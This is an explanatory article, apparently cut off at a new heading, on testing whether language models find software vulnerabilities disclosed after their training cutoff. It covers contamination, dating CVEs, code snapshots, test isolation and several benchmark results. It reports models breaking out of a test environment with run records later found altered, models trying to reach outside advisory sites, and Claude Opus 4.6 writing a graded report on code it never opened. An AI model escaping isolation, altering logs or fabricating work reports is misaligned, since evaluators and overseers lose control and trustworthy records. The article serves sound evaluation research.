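# Testing whether language models can find software vulnerabilities disclosed after their training data ends

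## Why the date of disclosure matters

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break its security, for instance by reading private data or crashing a server. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find real flaws of this kind in code. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that by October 2025 systems built on these models could find vulnerabilities in real software, prove them genuine and repair them without human intervention.

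It is harder to say how good any particular model is at finding vulnerabilities. Researchers can give the model an old copy of a program that still contains a known flaw and check whether it spots the flaw. But developers train models on huge collections of public text and code, which probably include write-ups of known flaws, so a model can pass either by analysing the code or by having read about the flaw. One way to avoid this is to test only on flaws that became public after the model's training data ends.

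Publicly known flaws are mostly referred to by CVE number, a public identifier for one vulnerability that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish a record for each. Each record has its own publication date. Under a definition the CVE Program (2020) adopted, a published record must contain the identifier, a prose description and at least one public reference, so people can normally already read about the flaw elsewhere.

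A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the software's maintainers nor the public know about, so no fix exists. An N-day, which some papers call a "1-day", is already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, reserves "zero-day" for flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available, which is a much smaller set. In the tests described here, a zero-day need not have been exploited.

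### One flaw, from first commit to CVE record

In an invented example, a programmer adds support for a new format to a library that reads image files in March 2019 and forgets to add a check on the size of the incoming file. The code is public, but nobody notices the flaw for almost seven years. That is a long time, but Lbath and colleagues report severe bugs that survived a decade or more in widely used code.

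On 12 January 2026 a security researcher spots the missing check and writes privately to the maintainers. The flaw is a zero-day until they read the message. After that, a few people know about it but the public does not. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the usual arrangement, the researcher agrees to keep the details private for a set time, often 90 days, so that the maintainers can repair the flaw first. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates such cases, divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

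The maintainers confirm the report and, on 20 March, add the missing check to the library's public repository. Their brief note doesn't mention security, but anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. On 2 April they release a new version with an advisory, a short public notice telling users to upgrade. The CVE record appears on 15 April. On 10 May the researcher publishes a blog post that explains the flaw line by line. Users continue to install the fix for months.

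So "the date of disclosure" could mean 20 March, 2 April or 15 April. The CVE record comes last, which is common. This is the normal order for the Linux kernel. According to the kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel team automatically assigns an identifier only after a fix is in a stable version, although people can ask for one earlier.

### Memory or analysis

Suppose an examiner gives a model the library as it stood in February 2026, and the model correctly reports the missing check. Suppose also that the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is 30 June 2026. By then the fix, the advisory, the CVE record and the blog post had been public for weeks, and training on any of them could have taught the model to connect this library and function with this mistake. The model might have found the missing check by tracing the code, or it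 might have partly recalled the blog post, and its answer may not show which.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Contamination means that test answers, or material that reveals them, are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping the test secret does not help much in fields such as cybersecurity, because test writers base the questions on public documents. The advisory for the invented library can reveal the answer even if the test itself never leaks.

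In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model to attack a set of known Linux flaws, and in a few cases it referred to walkthroughs that other people had already published. Korda and Evron (2026) argue in *OpenAnt* that the standard security test suites and many reproduced CVE examples are openly available, so high accuracy on them may reflect memorisation. The evidence on how much memorisation inflates scores is mixed.

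### A flaw that is new to the model and old to the examiner

The same February copy can be given to a model whose training data ends on 31 December 2025, before any of the documents that reveal the flaw existed. The faulty code had been public since 2019 and was quite possibly in that data, but nothing there identified it as faulty. The model is therefore in roughly the same position as the researcher in January 2026. The examiner, working in June, can mark the answer using the fix, the advisory and the CVE record.

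A post-cutoff vulnerability, one that first became public after the tested model's cutoff, stands in for a zero-day because the examiner can test for a flaw that is unknown to the model. The knowledge that the flaw exists must be new, but the code can be any age, as with a real zero-day.

Some evaluators use real zero-days instead. Carlini and colleagues chose them because a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data, so, in their words, "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". Korda and Evron made the same choice. For ruling out memory, zero-days provide better evidence than any dated test, because they do not depend on what a developer says about its training data.

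A search for zero-days has no list of known vulnerabilities to score the model against, so the examiner can check each flaw the model reports but can't count the ones it missed. For this reason, Lbath and colleagues based their correctness scale on precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, rather than recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that it finds. Outsiders also have trouble checking zero-day claims while the flaws remain unpatched. Fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found were fully patched when they wrote, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Anyone who can run the model and obtain the old code can repeat a test that uses published flaws.

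The substitution works only if three things hold.

1. The cutoff date is true.
2. The date of first publication is true.
3. The model cannot look the answer up during the test.

Outsiders usually cannot verify when a model's training data ends. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used plugin flaws disclosed between 15 September and 27 October 2025 and assumed, without being able to confirm it, that the models' data ended in the first half of that year. The paper finds no indication of leakage because every model missed a flaw that had been public since 15 September. This is weak evidence, since a model can miss one flaw and remember another. When a developer publishes no cutoff, it is more cautious to assume that training could have continued until the model's release. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) uses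 the release date of the model's weights as the latest possible cutoff.

The invented library shows how relying on the CVE publication date can mislead. A model with a cutoff of 5 April 2026 could have read both the fix and the advisory, yet a test that used the CVE date of 15 April would count the flaw as new. A model cannot have learned the answer in training if every public trace of the flaw is later than its true cutoff. If some trace is earlier, the model might have learned the answer or might never have come across it, and the Windows kernel paper rightly cautions that dates alone cannot show which.

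A model with a search tool could fetch the advisory, whatever its training cutoff. It may also find the fix without internet access. Angulo and colleagues describe test environments whose copy of the software came with its full history of changes, including the later fix. They stress that this kind of contamination is specific to each run, so a benchmark's publishers cannot guarantee that other people's runs are free of it.

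Under all three conditions, the model can still draw on its knowledge of similar flaws. The missing size check in the invented library resembles thousands of older mistakes that the model has certainly read about. Angulo and colleagues treat familiarity with a pattern as a possible form of contamination, and note that writing new questions after the cutoff does not remove it. However, they count prior access as contamination only when it lets the system score without using the ability it is supposed to have. Human auditors also work by recognising familiar kinds of mistake, so recognising an old mistake in an unfamiliar place looks like part of the skill of finding flaws in code. It is much weaker support for a claim that the model can find new kinds of flaw.

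### Finding a flaw is one task among four

People often cite benchmarks of quite different tasks together as evidence that AI is "good at vulnerabilities". Four tasks are common, and they differ mainly in how much information the model receives at the start.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The software, with no flaw pointed out | A report of a real vulnerability and its location |
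| Reproduction | The software and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Exploitation | The software and a known flaw, often with a triggering input | A working attack |
| Repair | The software and evidence of the flaw | A change that removes the flaw and breaks nothing else |

*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 cases from 188 software projects, mainly tests reproduction. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that triggers it in the unfixed program. This takes skill, but the description contains most of what a discoverer would have to find out. *CyberGym* also has other settings, including one for open exploration. *ExploitGym* (2026), with 898 cases, gives the model both a description and a triggering input, from which it must build an attack.

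The date of disclosure matters for testing repair as well as discovery. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most $5 to spend on each task, passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in an earlier benchmark called SEC-bench. Those tasks supply the vulnerable code, an error report and an input that triggers the flaw, so the figure doesn't show whether the model would have found any of the flaws unaided. *PatchBench* notes that models may have reproduced the developers' published patches from memory, and that a patch can pass by suppressing the one crash that the test checks.

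A model that succeeds at one security task may still do poorly at another. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

Task names can also mislead. *BountyBench* (2025) follows good practice by scoring Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks separately on the same systems, but its Detect task requires a working exploit. A model that described the flaw perfectly but could not trigger it would score nothing on that task. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers discovery, triggering and repair in one benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities. The tests that follow use Lbath and colleagues' definition of discovery, in which the model reports a real vulnerability without being pointed to a candidate.

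### Where the idea came from

Splitting a test at the training cutoff began outside security, with programming puzzles. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, an early version of *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) treated the cutoff as a natural experiment. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, two websites that had been releasing problems for years. Some problems dated from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended, and others from after.

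A fall in scores alone would have proved little, because newer problems might be harder. So Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem appeared in public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a rough measure of how often a model would have met it in training. If a model solves problems by working them out, this count should not matter once difficulty is accounted for. For GPT-4 on Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the count had no effect. On Project Euler, the increase before the cutoff was 47.8%, and neither model solved any problem from after it. Roberts and colleagues could not exclude a hidden factor, and they noted that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. They also predicted that benchmarks would stay useful for less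 and less time, as each new model's training data came to include problems that had been new to the last one.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, tagged each with its release date, and compared newer models only on problems released after their cutoffs. If a developer had not published a cutoff, it used the model's release date. DeepSeek's model scored sharply lower on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o did so on those released from November 2023, the month after its stated cutoff.

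This method suits contest problems unusually well because each problem becomes public all at once, on the day of the contest. Applying it to security takes more care because information about a vulnerability comes out in stages, as in the example of the invented library.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 47 suffered, or probably suffered, from data leakage, meaning that a model's training data included possible test material or other data that would not normally be available in practice. They recommend drawing test data entirely from after the training cutoff where possible, and otherwise comparing scores from before and after the cutoff or probing the model directly for memorised material. They tried such a probe on PrimeVul, a well-known collection of older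 flaws, by giving seven models the first half of developers' notes and code and asking them to complete the rest. They found no sign that any of the models had memorised the collection. This is encouraging, but a model could be unable to complete the text and still know which function had the bug, so the probe does not replace testing on new flaws.

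## How a dated test is built

Before the first run, the examiner has to choose a model, establish when its training data ends and when each vulnerability was disclosed, and keep the answers out of the model's reach. Establishing the dates and keeping the answers out of reach are both harder than they sound.

### The model version and its cutoff

A cutoff date applies to one version of a model, so the examiner needs a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) do not change after a stated date. The examiner can download an open-weight model and keep the copy. If a model runs only on a company's servers, the examiner has to trust the model name in the request, and the same name may refer to different versions at different times.

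In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well language models spot fabricated citations in scientific papers. Most of the model names they used were aliases that could be moved to a different version, and the services that hosted the models changed during the study. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine citations in their main set in May 2026, and 15.4% under the same name in September. Kim and colleagues therefore present their results as dated snapshots, which a new run may not reproduce. In a dated security test, a silent change of version could add noise, and if the newer version has newer training data, that data may also include flaws disclosed after the old version's data ended.

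After fixing the model version, the examiner needs its cutoff date, and a developer may publish two. The "reliable knowledge" cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge of events is fairly thorough. The training-data cutoff is the date of the newest material in the training data. Anthropic's documentation has listed both for some Claude models. The training-data cutoff is later because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Data collected in June therefore contains a lot about the previous year but little about May.

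A dated test should use the training-data cutoff rather than the reliable cutoff, because a single advisory in the training data can be enough to give a flaw away. The reliable cutoff is more useful for judging whether a model is up to date. Suppose a model has a reliable cutoff of 31 January 2026 and a training-data cutoff of 31 May, and the fix, the advisory, the CVE record and the blog post about the invented image library all appeared between those dates. An examiner who used the January date would count the flaw as new to the model, even though all four may be in its training data.

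Even the training-data cutoff can be too early a starting point for the test, because developers train models in stages and the later stages may use newer material. GPT-4's training, for example, included a small amount of later data. The release date is safer, but using it excludes usable cases. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Android apps, reports that Anthropic gives May 2026 as the end of Claude Opus 5's training data. The company published the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, in July. Using the release date would exclude flaws disclosed between the two dates, most of which the model had probably never seen.

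### Dating the vulnerability

For the vulnerability, the date that matters is when something public first revealed the flaw, and one recorded date per flaw is not enough to establish it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *CheckerBench*, for which they had to date 300 cases from real CVE records and did so with unusual care. Their benchmark tests whether models can write rules for code-scanning programs, which is a different task from discovery.

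One of these cases is CVE-2026-10722, a flaw in the software library cilium/ebpf. Its CVE record appeared on 3 June 2026, but the record links to a fix that the maintainers had merged into the public code on 27 May. Anyone could have read the fix a week before the record was published. Proposed fixes on GitHub are normally visible before maintainers merge them, so the first public trace of the flaw may be even older.

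Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, a day after the fix and before the CVE date. By CVE date, the flaw is one of only three in the benchmark that are newer than the model, even though its fix is older. A company could hardly have trained a model on a change made the day before release, and He and colleagues do not infer that it did. But the gap between the two dates can be much longer, as with the 26 days in the invented image library.

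The cilium/ebpf case is not isolated. In 48 of the 300 tasks, the CVE record itself mentions a public event dated before the record was published. He and colleagues therefore keep several dates for each flaw: the publication of the CVE record, any disclosure date stated by the organisation that assigned the identifier, other dated public events, and separately checked evidence of when the patch appeared.

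They also warn against dates that look useful but do not show when something became public:

- the year in a CVE identifier
- the date on which someone reserved the identifier
- the date on which someone discovered the flaw
- the timestamps in Git, the system that most projects use to record changes to their code

An organisation can reserve a vulnerability identifier long before it publishes anything under it. A Git timestamp normally records when a programmer made a change, which may be weeks before the programmer shared it.

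If the date a flaw became public is uncertain, it is better to err on the early side. A CVE date tends to make a flaw look newer than it is, so the test may include cases the model saw in training. Using the discovery date instead makes the flaw look older, but this only excludes some usable cases.

A dated advisory proves that the flaw was public by then, but no amount of searching can prove that it had never come up earlier on some mailing list. He and colleagues accept this limit and do not certify any of their tasks as unseen based on publication dates alone.

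Closed-source software has no public repository to search for the fix, so DeepBinary, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, dates each flaw by the release of the Microsoft security update that fixed it. A program compares the Windows files before and after each update and lists the functions that changed. A language model picks out changes that look like security fixes, traces each one to the flaw behind it and writes a report, which the researchers check by hand. This produced 228 dated fixes from updates released between January and September 2026. The method does not depend on anyone announcing the flaw, so it could also date a fix that has no CVE record.

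### Which cases count for which model

A flaw can be used to test a model if its first public trace appeared after the model's training cutoff.

Real cutoffs are often too vague to apply the rule directly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, collected the published cutoffs of the models they tested on KEX-bench, a benchmark of known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. OpenAI gave an exact date for GPT-5.4, 31 August 2025, but Anthropic gave only a month for Claude Opus 4.6, May 2025. They found no cutoff documented by the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

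| Source | Date of the flaw | Date of the model | If the cutoff is only a month | If there is no published cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | CVE publication | Documented knowledge cutoff | Leave out flaws from that month | Leave the model unclassified |
| DeepBinary | Release of the Windows update with the fix | Published knowledge cutoff | Count flaws from that month as possibly known | Use the release date of the weights |
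| He and colleagues | CVE publication, with earlier traces noted | Public release date | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The rules for a month-only cutoff differ because they serve different purposes. Jang and colleagues wanted to sort flaws into a group from before the cutoff and a group from after it. They left out flaws from the cutoff month, which could belong to either group and might have blurred the difference between them. DeepBinary set an upper limit on how many of the models' findings could have come from memory, so it counted every doubtful case as possibly remembered. When it later compared fixes from before and after each cutoff, it also left out the updates it could not place on either side.

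The two rules have the same effect in a dated test, since neither lets a doubtful flaw count as new. Both teams also assume the model may have seen any flaw published on the day of the cutoff.

The choice matters more for models without a published cutoff. If the examiner leaves them unclassified, the test cannot cover them. Using the release date keeps them in the test but excludes any eligible flaws disclosed before release. DeepBinary used the release date for three of its seven models. This seems the better rule when there are plenty of recent flaws to choose from, and developers who publish an exact cutoff benefit from a larger test.

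When several models take part, each has its own list of eligible flaws. This is fair to each model but makes their scores hard to compare, because models with different cutoffs are tested on different flaws. A direct comparison needs flaws newer than every model in it, and there may be none. The newest CVE record in CheckerBench dates from 26 June 2026, and five of the seven models came out after that. Of the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 has three later cases and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has one. KEX-bench has only three distinct flaws newer than any of its models' cutoffs.

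With so few cases, an examiner could easily be tempted to move the boundaries between time periods until the results look good. The procedure set out by He and colleagues prevents this. The examiner divides the flaws into half-year periods before looking at any scores, then merges neighbouring periods until each contains at least 20 distinct CVEs, without letting a period cross a model's release date. If a remaining group is too small, the examiner reports it with its case count and margin of error but doesn't fit a trend to it. Flaws with unresolved dates stay in a separate category.

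### Fixing the snapshot

The model then needs a snapshot, a copy of the software that contains the flaw and nothing that reveals it. Using the version immediately before each fix requires a separate snapshot for every flaw. DeepBinary uses a single version of Windows, the update of 9 December 2025. Every flaw that Microsoft fixed over the following months was present in that version, so one snapshot provides many flaws with different dates. The version number is a setting, so later testers can move the test to a newer version.

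A snapshot should contain the files as they stood at one moment, without the later changes that a copied Git repository usually includes. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that models score lower when testers block access to these changes, so at least some models had been benefiting from them.

In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) delete the version history and give the model only the files. Their benchmark tests whether models can tell if a known flaw in one software component affects a larger program that uses it, but the same precaution works equally well in tests of vulnerability discovery.

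Other files can reveal the answer. Angulo and colleagues mention material left in the test environment from earlier work and configuration files that contain the solution. A folder name can also help the model if it includes a CVE number, so He and colleagues give each task's folder a random name and remove the CVE number and the label for the type of flaw.

Old software can be hard to build, so examiners also have to pin the versions of the tools and libraries around it. They should check separately what the setup script installs. If it installs the current release of the library under test, the model may have both the repaired code and the vulnerable copy, and could find the vulnerability just by comparing them.

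### Closing off the answer during the test

Freezing a model's weights prevents further training, but the model can still look things up, so the examiner also has to control what it can access.

In DeepBinary, the model's working environment can reach only the service that runs the model, the web search tools are off, and the Windows machines under test can reach only each other. Some of the models tried to contact outside sites, including Microsoft's advisory site, and got no connection. An examiner who leaves the network open therefore cannot assume that models won't use it.

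Shi and colleagues, by contrast, allow web searches in VEX-BENCH. They can do so because security experts worked out the answers by hand and did not publish them online. A model may read all about the flaw in the component, but it still has to work out whether it affects the larger program. The answers to a dated discovery test come from public records, which makes them easy to check but means that a model with web access could look them up.

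Telling a model not to look up the answer is not a sufficient control, because the result then depends on whether the model obeys. Angulo and colleagues exclude such instructions from their list of safeguards for this reason. They recommend checking the record of each run for searches of the version history, visits to relevant web pages, or reasoning that shows the model found the answer instead of deriving it.

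Isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a security test broke out of their closed environment. Accounts differ on whether the models got the answers by breaking out, and the developer had deliberately relaxed their safety settings, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this might happen. The investigators also found that the records of those runs had been altered, so an examiner testing very capable models needs monitoring outside the environment as well as the model's own record.

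Few published results let a reader check any of this. Angulo and colleagues examined 41 developer releases and research papers, and none addressed all five types of contamination they distinguish. They propose including a short disclosure form with each score. The form allows "unknown" as an answer, which will often be the honest answer about a closed model's training data.

### Hints and private knowledge

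The examiner gives the model some information. The prompt in DeepBinary names the Windows component and its version and asks for every valid crash. It leaves out where to look, what type of flaw to look for and what earlier researchers found. Other discovery benchmarks reveal more. SEC-bench Pro, for example, names the source files and the type of flaw.

Hints in the prompt can reveal part of the answer even when a flaw was disclosed after the model's training data ends. Someone had to find the flaw before anyone could write "look for a memory error in this file", and in a large program choosing the file may be most of the work. Even the prompt "this program contains a vulnerability" gives the model information that a real auditor would not have. Such hints differ from contamination in the usual sense because the examiner gives them openly and to every model.

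Private knowledge is harder to account for, because the developer of the model under test sometimes finds a flaw before the public knows about it. Anthropic, for example, held many unpublished reports when its researchers described what Claude Mythos Preview had found. If such reports entered the training data of a later Claude model, the flaws in them would still look new by every public date. None of the evaluations described here reports that this has happened, but checking public dates would not reveal it.

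Testing creates a smaller version of the same problem. When a model runs on its developer's servers, everything it writes passes through them, including reports of flaws that are still secret. An outside examiner who later tests that developer's next model has to rely on the company's policy about training on customers' data. Examiners can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own machines.

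### Why a clean test set expires

A set of flaws is clean only for models whose training data ends before the flaws were disclosed. It goes out of date as developers release models with later cutoffs, as Roberts and colleagues predicted for programming problems. For example, a set of flaws disclosed in early 2026 could be used to test a model with a December 2025 cutoff, but none of it would be suitable for a model trained on data up to June 2026.

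One remedy is to attach dates to every case and recalculate which cases are eligible for each new model. This keeps old cases useful for testing old models and prevents their accidental use on new ones. But it adds no new cases, so the number eligible for the latest models shrinks towards zero, as it already has in CheckerBench.

The other remedy is to keep adding flaws, for instance in a new batch every month. How many flaws examiners can add depends heavily on how they collect them. Jang and colleagues, who had to reconstruct each kernel flaw by hand, had three post-cutoff CVEs and left regular renewal for future work. DeepBinary dated 228 fixes, 171 of which came out between July and September 2026, after every published cutoff among its models. A largely automatic process can therefore produce a substantial set within three months, at least for software that receives as many fixes as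 Windows.

In a test renewed monthly, the choice of cutoff date affects how soon a new model can be tested. If the examiner uses the training-data cutoff, there are usually a few months of eligible flaws by the time the model is released. With the release date as the cutoff, there are none on the first day, and the examiner has to wait until enough accumulate for a proper test.

Renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. One month's batch may contain many simple flaws and the next several very obscure ones, so a change in score may not reflect a difference between models. Examiners can check for this by running the same older, frozen model on each new batch. If its score also falls, the new batch is probably harder. This works only while the older model remains available, which is up to the developer unless the weights are public.

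Zhang and colleagues point out that a test with a fixed list of known flaws measures only whether a model can rediscover those flaws. Updating the list does not remove this limit, because the new list also contains only flaws that other people or systems have found.

### Old code and familiar mistakes

A model's training data can include a lot about a project even if the vulnerability being tested was disclosed later. Linux supplies 107 of the 300 tasks in CheckerBench, and any model trained on public code was probably trained on a great deal of Linux code and writing about its past flaws. Most of this material is more like a human auditor's experience than contamination.

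The difficult cases lie between general experience and knowledge of the specific answer. Suppose the programmer who forgot the size check in the invented library had copied the function from another project, which fixed the same mistake in 2023 under its own CVE. The first public trace of the library's flaw would still be from March 2026, but a model could have been trained on a 2023 advisory about nearly the same code and would only need to recognise the copy. Finding copies of known flaws is useful security work, but the examiner should date this flaw to 2023, because the information that gave it away was already public then.

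If the two projects only made the same kind of mistake in different code, the later date should be kept, because the model still has to notice the missing check and work out that an attacker could exploit it.

Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much a model depends on familiar surface details. Before scoring, the examiner chooses a set of changes that leave the task the same, such as new names for variables and functions. The model then attempts both the original and the altered version. A gap between the two scores that is larger than chance would suggest, but not prove, that the model relied on recognising the original. This test cannot determine what prior experience is fair, because that depends on what the examiner wants to claim. A model that finds flaws only in well-known projects might be very useful to the maintainers of Linux, but a company with private code would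 need to know whether the model can also find flaws in code it has never seen.

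## Results on vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff

Testers who find a vulnerability by hand can be fairly sure that no existing model was trained on a description of it. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, published in 2025 by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes a small test of this kind on OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan had recently audited ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and found a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. He judged the bug moderately difficult, something he could explain to a colleague in ten minutes. He gives no cutoff date for o3, but a write-up of such a recent discovery is very unlikely to have been in its training data.

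Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code in a single request, with no tools or other way to run code. He told it to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the request 100 times. By his count, o3 reported the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and raised a false alarm in 28. These add up to 102, so either one of the figures is slightly off or some runs fell into two groups. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

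Since o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, a user who ran it ten times would have slightly more than an even chance of seeing the flaw reported at least once, and would probably also get two or three false alarms. Heelan reads the comparison with Sonnet 3.7 as a two- to threefold improvement. That may be right, but with only one flaw tested, chance could easily produce the gap between Sonnet 3.7's 3 hits and o3's 8.

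Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all of ksmbd's commands, and ran it another 100 times. It found the original flaw only once. Among the other reports, Heelan noticed a second use-after-free, a zero-day that became CVE-2025-37899. He had not known about this flaw, so he could not have given away the answer. He estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise in this experiment at about 1 to 50.

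### What the examiner already knows

Even when a flaw is too new to be in the model's training data, the person running the test knows the answer and can let it influence what the model is shown. Heelan tried to limit this by selecting code one command at a time, as an automatic tool could. But he chose how much surrounding code to include based on what the model would need to recognise this flaw, and he named the right type of flaw in the request. The fall from 8 hits to 1 on the larger input gives a rough idea of how much a well-chosen extract can help.

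Heelan could also pick out the 8 correct reports because he already knew which flaw they should describe. A maintainer without the answer would have had to check about 36 reports, most of them wrong. Some of o3's reports showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the flaw he had found was incomplete, which he had missed. He doubts that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, a study of WordPress plugins, makes the effect of hints easier to see because it varied them. Six models received the complete code of four plugins, which ranged from about 12,000 to 350,000 lines. Each plugin had one known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The researchers used five prompts, from "Find vuln." to detailed instructions, and two of the prompts named the correct type of flaw. They ran each model three times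 on every combination of plugin and prompt, for a total of 60 attempts per model. Two of the researchers read the reports and counted a report as a hit if it matched the published flaw in type, location and the input involved.

| Model | Attempts that found the known flaw (of 60) | Prompt and plugin pairs with the same outcome in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 (63%) | 75% |
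| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 (48%) | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29 (48%) | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 (47%) | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 22 (37%) | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 21 (35%) | 50% |

No model found the flaw in one of the plugins, Responsive Lightbox, in a total of 90 attempts. The other three plugins accounted for 45 of each model's 60 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 38 of those 45. The percentages are less precise than they look because the sample is only four flaws, and repeated attempts only show how reliably a model finds each one. If the test had included a fifth plugin as hard as Responsive Lightbox, Opus's overall score would have been 51% instead of 63%.

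Prompts that named the type of flaw generally did better, although one of them was the worst prompt for MiniMax M2.5. The paper defends this hint by arguing that a user could run the same prompt once for each common type. That is reasonable, but every extra run produces more reports to check, and the study does not measure this extra work. The 360 reports contained over 1,600 findings, including 48 in one of Claude's reports. The two readers searched the findings for keywords from the known flaws and did not check the rest, so the table shows how often the right finding was somewhere in the report.

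For comparison, the researchers ran the free version of Semgrep, a conventional tool that matches code against fixed patterns. It found none of the four known flaws and reported 19 other issues. The models did better, but Semgrep's results depend on its rules, and the researchers used only standard rule sets.

### When a language model marks the answers

Reading every report by hand is manageable for four flaws but not for dozens of new ones each month. N-Day-Bench, a benchmark from the company Winfunc Research, uses a language model as the judge instead. It is meant to run monthly on flaws disclosed after the models' cutoffs. According to AI Beat (2026), its run of 13 April 2026 scanned 1,000 entries in GitHub's security advisory database and accepted 47.

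*N-Day-Bench* is a benchmark that its creator, mufeedvh (2026), announced on the discussion site Hacker News. For each case, one model reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model under test, which never sees the fix, can run up to 24 commands to explore the unpatched code before it writes a report. A third model scores the report without being told which model wrote it.

The top score was 83.93, for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.1 (80.13) finished just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (79.95), while Kimi K2.5 scored 77.18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 68.50. Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026) gives the same top three but puts GPT-5.3 fourth, at 77.81.

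The score of 83.93 measures the quality of the reports, not the percentage of flaws found. The judge grades each report on five criteria. Identifying the right target and tracing how untrusted data reaches the dangerous operation count for 30% each. The remaining 40% covers the flaw's impact, the quality of the evidence and whether the claims are overstated. A well-argued report can get partial marks even if it describes the flaw slightly wrongly.

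According to the announcement, each search also begins from "sink hints", pointers to the place in the code where untrusted data could do harm. These give the model a head start, although Clauday describes the test as having no hints.

Winfunc publishes the record of every run, which let readers of the announcement check the grading within hours. One of them, sigmoid10, described a case in which neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 could find the file named in the instructions. GPT-5.4 gave up after nine steps and was graded "missed". Claude Opus 4.6 used all 24 steps, then wrote a report on code it had never seen, and the judge graded the report "excellent". Sigmoid10 thought Claude had probably made the report up from similar code or flaws in its training data.

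The flaw may well have been new to Opus, but the model still passed without analysing the code. A hint about the location, general knowledge of what tends to go wrong there and a lenient judge were apparently enough. Evaluators can catch this by checking whether the model ever opened the relevant file, but not by checking disclosure dates.

Another reader, yorwba, found that GLM-5.1 had scored 93 for an incorrect report on the software project ONNX. The report described a check as missing from the code but quoted the lines that performed it. The real fix was for a different problem.

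Readers happened to open these two cases, so the cases do not give an error rate. If the overall score is an average over the 47 cases, each case is worth about 2.1 points, and removing the credit for these two reports would lower the scores of Opus and GLM-5.1 by roughly two points each. That correction would widen GPT-5.4's 3.8-point lead over GLM-5.1, but a few errors in the other direction would be enough to change the order.

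A third reader, croemer, objected that the judge produces the overall score itself, instead of a program calculating it from the five marks and their weights. Winfunc describes this as a deliberate trade-off that avoids a brittle formula. Croemer did not see how a weighted sum could be brittle, which seems right. Croemer also wanted the harness to be open source, since outsiders otherwise have to take it on trust.

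One commenter argued that nobody needs to check the results by hand, because the vulnerabilities are public and a program can validate them. Another replied that the doubt was about whether the judge is accurate. The second commenter has the stronger argument, because a public CVE record shows that a flaw exists, but someone still has to decide whether a written report describes that flaw or a similar one. In the first day of discussion, mufeedvh did not respond to the points about the records or the judge.

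AI Beat cautions that the 47 advisories the benchmark accepted may lean towards certain types of flaw or project, because it rejected about 95% of those it scanned. Results from a single run on so few cases can also vary a good deal by chance, which is one reason to wait for several months of results before comparing models.

### One model in two harnesses

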